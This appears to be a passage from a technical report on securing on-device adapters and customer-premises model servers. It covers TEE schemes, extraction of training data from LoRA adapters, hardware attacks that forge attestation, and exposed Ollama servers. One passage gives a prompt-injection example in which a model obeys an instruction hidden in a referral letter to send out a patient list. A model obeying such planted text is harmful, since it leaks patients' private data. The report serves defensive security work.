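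*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce this delay by keeping in the TEE only the adapters that would help a thief most and running the rest openly on the GPU. To find them, it adds random noise during training and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to rank the adapters by their effect on model theft. Presumably, a thief needs an adapter if disturbing it makes the stolen copy much worse. The system then prunes the shielded adapters, so the TEE holds fewer weights and exchanges smaller intermediate results with the GPU.

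Attackers' surrogate models reached about 39 percent accuracy, roughly the same as when the TEE held every adapter. Answers came two to three times as fast as with the best earlier systems of this kind, and the TEE needed a quarter as much memory.

As with TensorShield, the exposed weights come from private training, and a stronger attack than those tested might exploit them. A developer who can accept the delay is safer keeping every adapter in the TEE, provided the TEE also masks the data it exchanges with the GPU.

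### LoREnc: a base model with a missing part

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is for developers who want to keep the base model secret as well as the adapter. It removes the most important part of each protected layer before the base model goes onto the phone, and the authorised adapter supplies the missing part.

LoREnc uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns and gives the strength of each. It usually removes the four strongest patterns from a layer, which changes the matrix more than removing any other four would. The layer loses its largest responses to the input, and the resulting errors pass through every later layer.

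Four patterns form a matrix of rank 4, so an adapter can store them. LoREnc adds them to the developer's adapter and splits the sum again. The four strongest patterns of the sum become a key that the TEE protects, and the rest becomes the adapter file on the phone. Adding the base, the stored adapter and the key gives exactly the original fine-tuned weights.

The table shows a layer with two inputs, both equal to 1, and two outputs. Here LoREnc removes one pattern.

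| | Weights for the first output | Weights for the second output | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | (9, 2) | (2, 6) | 11 and 8 |
| Strongest pattern, which becomes the key | (8, 4) | (4, 2) | 12 and 6 |
| Base on the phone | (1, −2) | (−2, 4) | −1 and 2 |
| Stored adapter | (0.5, −1) | (−1, 2) | −0.5 and 1 |
| Phone's base plus stored adapter | (1.5, −3) | (−3, 6) | −1.5 and 3 |
| The same plus the key | (9.5, 1) | (1, 8) | 10.5 and 9 |

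Without the key, the second output is larger. With it, the first is larger, as in the original.

Ahn and colleagues tested this mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. Without the key, a score for how well the images match their captions fell from 0.267 to 0.118, and the images lost all recognizable structure. With the key, five adapters worked as before. In language models without the key, perplexity rose by 120 for GPT-2, which began repeating a single word, and by 8,793 for Llama 3 8B. Sana-0.6B, a compact image model, needed more patterns removed. Dogs and aeroplanes were still recognizable when four per layer were removed, but not when 16 were.

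The method adds very little arithmetic. On a Galaxy Fold 4, the middle part of Stable Diffusion took 0.463 seconds with the method and 0.462 without it. These times come from a standard Android benchmark app, so they probably don't include the delay of exchanging data with a TEE. If the app instead copies the key into ordinary memory, the owner of a rooted phone can take it. Ahn and colleagues don't consider attacks that use leaked keys.

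The LoREnc paper claims practical resistance to known recovery methods, not a cryptographic guarantee. Spectral DeTuning, which estimates a base model's weights by comparing many fine-tuned versions of it, failed against LoREnc. Retraining the damaged base model was more successful, as one pass through 100,000 images raised the caption score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. With 64 patterns removed per layer, the same attack reached only 0.187, but the phone test took 28 percent longer than without protection.

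LoREnc seems to offer little protection to a developer who fine-tunes a public model. In the table, the stored adapter is identical to the developer's original. A thief could add it to the public base and get (9.5, 1) and (1, 8) without the key. In a real layer, the stored adapter would differ somewhat from the original, but it should be close whenever the base's strongest patterns are much stronger than the changes from fine-tuning. Ahn and colleagues used public models as stand-ins for secret ones and did not test an attacker who has the undamaged base.

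### What a personal adapter reveals about its owner

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues called the security of on-device training unexplored. They noted that training exposes gradients and weight updates as well as the user's data. Research published around then and since has measured how much training data adapters retain, mostly on servers.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight on a small model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal phone adapter that has 17.4 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold more than 4 MB, so it has room to store private text.

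Tan and colleagues also planted secret eight-digit numbers in ordinary training data and trained a model on it for three passes. The last column below converts the average number of stored bits into a rough estimate of the chance that the model gives the secret number when asked.

| Times the number appears in the data | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
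| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

A number that appears in one message is therefore fairly safe, but one in the user's email signature is at risk if the attacker knows what to ask.

Repetition probably explains much of the disagreement between other experiments. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that LoRA versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3 copied almost no training text. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), LoRA reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, but duplicated text and longer prompts increased it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that LoRA no longer prevented memorization after 20 passes through a list of names and identity numbers. The iPhone training runs made three passes. *Unmasking the Secret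 Code* (2026) reports that the risk also depends greatly on how a secret appears in the text, so a model that passes one extraction test may fail another.

An attacker who already has a message may only want to know whether the user's phone trained on it. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested 15 attacks of this kind. Given one training example and one unseen example, an attacker could tell which was which 77.5 percent of the time. A public base model makes this easier, because if the adapter predicts a text much better than the base model does, that text was probably in the training data.

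How much of an instruction document can be recovered from an adapter also depends on what the adapter learned to write. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to reconstruct such documents from adapters. They attached each adapter to its base model and trained a second small adapter to make the model write out the document. They recovered 80 to 93 percent of the instructions in the document's prose when the original training had taught the model to recite it. When the training had taught only the behaviour the document describes, they recovered 1 to 2 percent, no better than with an unrelated adapter.

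An adapter that drafts emails based on the user's old ones is closer to the first case, though it learns many texts instead of one. An adapter that picks film tags is closer to the second, but it can still reveal the user's habits. In another test by Swadha and colleagues, an AI agent compared models with and without adapters that followed an arbitrary hidden rule, and it identified the rule in 10 of 12 sessions.

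Deleting the training data doesn't remove what the adapter learned. Heirloom moves a personal adapter to a new base model after the phone has discarded the user's labels, such as the tags they gave to films. The old model tags the stored film descriptions again, and the new adapter learns from those tags. Accuracy came within 1.7 percentage points of retraining with the real tags. A thief with the adapter and a list of the films could recover many of the user's tags in the same way.

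An attacker whose malware controls the phone's operating system can usually read the messages directly, so stealing the adapter gains them little. The theft is more useful once the user has deleted the messages, or when a copy of the adapter leaves the phone in a backup.

### Differential privacy with one person's data

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result. At each training step, the software shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a set length, adds up the gradients in the batch and adds random noise. A number called epsilon measures the strength of the guarantee. With an epsilon of 1, including a record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small probability of failure.

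Even weak differential privacy settings can stop known attacks. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), attempts to identify the training examples of a LoRA adapter for a Llama model with 1 billion weights did little better than guessing at an epsilon of 10. The formal guarantee at that setting is much weaker, since it allows a single training example to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000.

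The main drawback is lower accuracy. Slides by Samsung Research (2026) report a drop of about 30 percent, and compare it with a 10 percent slowdown for running a model in a confidential virtual machine. The loss could be worse for a single user, because the amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size and so matters much less when the software adds up many gradients first. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), this kind of fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and large batches. The paper's runs took about 24 hours each on a data-centre GPU.

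The iPhone updated its adapter after every record, making 1,215 updates in three passes through 405 records. With batches of 100, it would make only 12. Thirty passes would allow about 120 updates, but at the measured rates they would take 17 hours and nearly five full battery charges. Each extra pass would also weaken the guarantee unless the software added more noise. Shortening the gradients should add little work by comparison, since the phone already processes one record at a time and the adapter is small.

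Better algorithms can recover some of the accuracy. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) describes a method that raised an image model's accuracy from 56 to 75 percent at an epsilon of 1, while using half the memory of the standard method. But this result was for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server.

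Privacy noise has a clearer purpose there, because a dishonest server can recover training data from the updates by tampering with the model it sends out (*MineGrad*, 2026). In *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), each device limits the size of its adapter's matrices and adds noise before sharing them. This protects the shared matrices but not the original adapter stored on the phone.

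The guarantee also protects only one record at a time, which is too little for a personal adapter because the same fact about the user may appear in many records. For a fact that appears in 20 records, the limit on privacy loss is 20 times as high, so an epsilon of 1 becomes 20. A developer could apply the guarantee to the user's whole history instead, but then the adapter could learn hardly anything about the user it was trained to learn about.

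### Training inside a TEE

A TEE could protect the adapter without reducing its accuracy. Memory shouldn't be the obstacle, since MeBP trained a 3-billion-weight model in 662 MB and TZ-LLM obtained about 8 GB for TrustZone.

Training speed is a harder problem. TZ-LLM's first, CPU-only version took 165 seconds to read 512 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model. Training with checkpointing takes about three times as much computation as reading the same text, so a 3-billion-weight model would train at roughly 3 tokens per second on that board, and the 405-record history would take more than 60 hours. If the NPU sped up training as much as it sped up reading, the time would fall to about five hours.

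That would require new software inside the TEE. Zheng and colleagues run all the multiplications by frozen weights on the NPU and the adapter's calculations on the CPU, but both processors work in the normal world. A protected version would also have to isolate the NPU, because the intermediate results that pass through it can reveal the user's text.

*DistilLock* uses a TEE to protect the developer's model during fine-tuning on the user's device. The secret model runs in the TEE and acts as a teacher for another model, so the user's data stays on the device and the user can't read the teacher's weights. To save time, DistilLock sends disguised weights to an ordinary accelerator. If the teacher is a fine-tuned public model, the attacks on such disguises may apply here too.

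*VeilTune* (2026) protects both the training data and the adapter with a protocol between the data's holder and the adapter's developer. If both follow it, neither sees the other's secret. The developer receives the finished adapter, so the protocol is better suited to a company that wants to learn from customers' data than to a user who wants a private assistant.

For most phones, the practical approach is to protect the adapter as carefully as the messages it was trained on, by encrypting it in storage, keeping it out of unencrypted backups, and retraining it when the user deletes something sensitive. Retraining would take about three minutes for the median user in the movie-tagging test.

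## Releasing models to small servers on a customer's premises

A clinic that needs a larger model than a phone can run, and wants patients' records to stay in the building, can install a supplier's model on its own server. Like an app developer, the supplier must then protect its model on a machine someone else controls, because the clinic has administrator rights and can open the case. The clinic takes a risk too, since the supplier's software will read its records. For such sites, Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends collecting evidence about the machine and its software before releasing any keys, credentials or weights.

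### From installation to the first answer

The evidence consists of attestation, which shows what the server is running, and provenance, which records where the model and other components came from and which build system produced them. Microsoft requires both because the model could be poisoned or the server compromised, and neither check covers both risks. A signature on the model file shows who signed it but not whether the build machine was compromised, so that machine must also provide evidence of its own state.

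At the clinic, the installation could go like this:

1. The supplier builds the model package on an attested machine, encrypts the weights and signs a record of how it made them.
2. The clinic's server attests its firmware, operating system and inference software to the supplier's verification service.
3. The service also checks the provenance of each component, and sends the key to the weights only if both checks succeed.
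4. The clinic checks the same evidence for itself before it gives the software access to the patient database.

Microsoft treats the release as a renewable lease. If a technician later installs a different graphics driver, the server's next report won't match and the supplier can refuse to renew. The lease works only if the decrypted weights stay inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the clinic can't copy them.

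Even a genuine model on a genuine server can do harm. For example, it might follow an instruction hidden in a referral letter to send the patient list to an outside address. Microsoft therefore puts a separate program, the mediator, between the model and everything it can act on. The mediator holds the credentials and applies fixed rules. When the model proposes an appointment, the mediator could check that the action is on its list of permitted actions, concerns one patient and doesn't exceed an hourly limit. Irreversible actions need independent approval or another safeguard.

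### If the server goes offline after installation

A supplier can check the server once, during installation, and tie the key to the approved state, much as the TPM scheme described earlier does for a few layers. The server can then restart without contacting anyone, but the supplier gets no further evidence of the server's state. Microsoft warns that disconnected sites can't rely on live threat detection, policy updates or revocation, so they have to verify and enforce the rules locally.

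A second computer at the clinic could check the server if it already has the approved values and the chip maker's certificates. This would help the clinic detect malware on the server, but it wouldn't protect the supplier from the clinic, which controls both machines. The supplier can only set an expiry date in advance, which has the same drawbacks as the offline licences described earlier.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that offline operation can delay patching and oversight. If researchers find a flaw in the server's firmware, the supplier can refuse to renew a connected server's leases until the customer installs the fix, but an offline server will keep opening the model on the flawed firmware. Microsoft advises sites to postpone risky operations when the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. For example, a clinic could let an offline assistant answer staff questions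 but hold back medicine orders until the server passes a new check.

### How server processors and GPUs protect a running model

Confidential computing on a server combines attestation with memory encryption. The processor encrypts data on its way to RAM, using a key that stays inside the chip, and blocks other software from reading the decrypted data. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. A TDX virtual machine can run ordinary Linux with standard AI software, which makes TDX easier to use than SGX, but that whole system becomes part of the trusted computing base.

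Encryption alone does not prevent replay of old memory. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from 2026, explains that a hostile host can put back an old encrypted copy of a memory page without decrypting it, and the virtual machine will carry on with outdated data. AMD's earlier SEV and SEV-ES had no defence against this. SEV-SNP adds a table that records which virtual machine owns each page, and the hardware enforces it against the host's software.

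NVIDIA's hardware support begins with its Hopper generation, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026). The GPU depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. The H100, a Hopper card, doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between cards. The newer B100 encrypts both.

### The cost for language models

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights on Intel servers, and the smallest on a rented H100. It compared each setup with the same hardware without protection.

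| Setup | Overhead |
|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| SGX, two processors | Up to 230% |
| H100 in confidential mode | 4.4–7.5% |

With one processor, up to about half of the TDX overhead came simply from running the model in a virtual machine. With two, the processors have to encrypt everything they send each other, and the software often stores data in the wrong processor's memory. A clinic is therefore better off with a model that fits in one processor's memory. All the single-processor setups generated text faster than people read.

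Document search ran only 6 to 7 percent slower when Chrapek and colleagues put a search database and its ranking models inside TDX. The clinic could therefore keep its patient documents in the same protected machine as the model.

The overhead tends to shrink when the server handles many requests together, because it then does more arithmetic with each weight it fetches from encrypted memory. The H100's overhead comes mainly from encrypted transfers to the CPU and the time needed to start each calculation, but larger batches and longer prompts reduce it too. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

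A small clinic rarely has many requests at once, which favours the CPU. At cloud rental prices, Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX for small batches, and the same at 128 simultaneous requests. The CPU is also cheaper to buy, at about $10,700 for the processor in that comparison and $30,000 for the H100, which also needs a host server. The CPU soon loses its advantage as prompts get longer, so a clinic that summarizes long patient files may still want a GPU.

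### Servers without these features

Many machines that a small firm might already own can't do any of this. NVIDIA's A100 and older cards have no confidential mode, and neither does the DGX Spark. Intel has discontinued SGX on consumer processors. On Intel's server processors, SGX and TDX require at least eight memory modules, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). That many modules are a considerable expense while memory prices are high.

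AMD's consumer processors have lost even a simpler protection, memory encryption. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a firmware update turned it off on ordinary Ryzen chips, while the Pro versions keep it. Memory encryption makes it harder to read data from the memory chips, but it never hid a program from the computer's administrator.

Older AMD servers with only SEV or SEV-ES lack the page table that SEV-SNP added. EPYC Milan servers support SEV-SNP, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts a secret at the root of their attestation, so a supplier can't put much trust in their attestation reports. The supplier should assume that the clinic can copy the weights from any of these servers.

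### Attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025, researchers broke the protection of current servers with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacks exploit a trade-off in the encryption: server processors turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value every time. SGX on PCs varied the result with each write, but Chuang and colleagues put its limit at 512 MB of protected memory, compared with 1 TB on servers. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes 14 GB, so it would not have fit in the memory that the stronger method could protect.

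Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which manipulates signals to reach memory the processor should protect. The TEE.fail team recorded encrypted traffic and used repeated values to work out Intel's attestation keys. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a board that makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new.

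| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | DDR4 | Access to protected memory | KU Leuven |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000, second-hand | DDR5 | Stolen attestation keys on Intel; stolen signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Chuang and colleagues |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Access to protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

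The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Developing the three attacks took specialists a good deal of research, but repeating one takes much less, and the DDRop team has published its designs.

The chip makers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) says it never promised that its memory encryption would protect against such equipment, citing its own 2021 publication, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that such hardware should withstand physical access.

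Intel recommends a stricter integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Even in that mode, DDRop can forge the attestation of an attacker's own virtual machine. Better encryption would require new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

### Why it matters who holds the machine

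In a cloud data centre, guards and locked racks make up for much of this weakness, because an attacker has to be an insider or get past them. At the clinic, the party the supplier wants to keep out owns the building and can work on the server for as long as it likes.

Forged attestation does the most damage because the whole release procedure depends on attestation being genuine. A dishonest customer could start a virtual machine that copies the weights and have it report that it is running the approved software. The report would match, so the supplier's service would send the key. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated something close to this. They used an attestation from a different computer to pass NVIDIA's confidential computing check while their workload ran with no protection.

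The customer also controls the host's software, which is enough for some attacks. *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* both describe ways for a malicious host to extract data from AMD's protected virtual machines. A supplier should make up-to-date firmware a condition of every lease, though this is hard to enforce offline.

Attestation doesn't normally show where a machine is, either. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the client noticing. In Sakurai's scheme, an organization signs the unique number of each processor it manages, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors.

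With such a certificate for the clinic's server, the supplier can release the model only to the processor it has registered, so attestation keys stolen from other machines are useless. But the certificate would prove that the clinic manages the server, which doesn't protect the supplier if the clinic itself is the thief. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines. The scheme would protect the supplier better if a hosting company that both sides trust kept the server.

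The clinic's own secrets are in less danger, because a burglar or a visiting technician would have to both install the board and control the operating system, and the clinic can lock the server room. The hardware still helps the supplier, because stealing the model requires deliberately breaking the server's protections instead of just copying a file. That may be enough for a modestly priced model. If losing the weights would ruin the supplier's business, the supplier should keep them off customers' premises.

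### Model servers open to the internet

A small firm is much more likely to leave its model server open to strangers than to be attacked with an interposer. By default, Ollama, a popular open-source program for running language models, accepts requests only from the same computer, at the local address 127.0.0.1 on port 11434. Changing one setting to 0.0.0.0 makes it listen on every network the computer is connected to. An office might do this so that several people can share the server, and accidentally expose it to the internet.

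*Silent Brothers*, a joint project between SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scans. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 appeared over 100 times and accounted for three quarters of all sightings.

Later counts vary widely. In April 2026, Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 hosts with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Cisco Talos had found 1,139 with the same query in September 2025, but some of the increase is because Shodan has become better at recognizing Ollama. In May, the security company Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). A cumulative count over ten months will exceed a single search, so these figures don't give a reliable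 growth rate, but even the lowest recent count is in the tens of thousands.

Strangers who find an open server can use it at the owner's expense. If the server can search internal documents, they can ask it for the contents. Nearly half of the hosts in the SentinelLABS scans advertised that their models could call external tools, so a stranger might also be able to make the models use those tools. Cyera found a flaw that let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory, including other users' conversations. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw in February 2026, but servers that haven't been updated are still vulnerable.

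As with the language model in Chrome, a TEE doesn't help here, because the protected model answers whoever the server lets in.

If only one computer needs the model, the owner should keep Ollama's default address. An office that shares a server should give it an address on the internal network, block port 11434 at the firewall, and require each user to log in through a program placed in front of Ollama. Staff who work from home can connect through a VPN, an encrypted link into the office network. The office can then check whether the server is still open to the internet by trying to reach it from a phone on mobile data with the VPN off.
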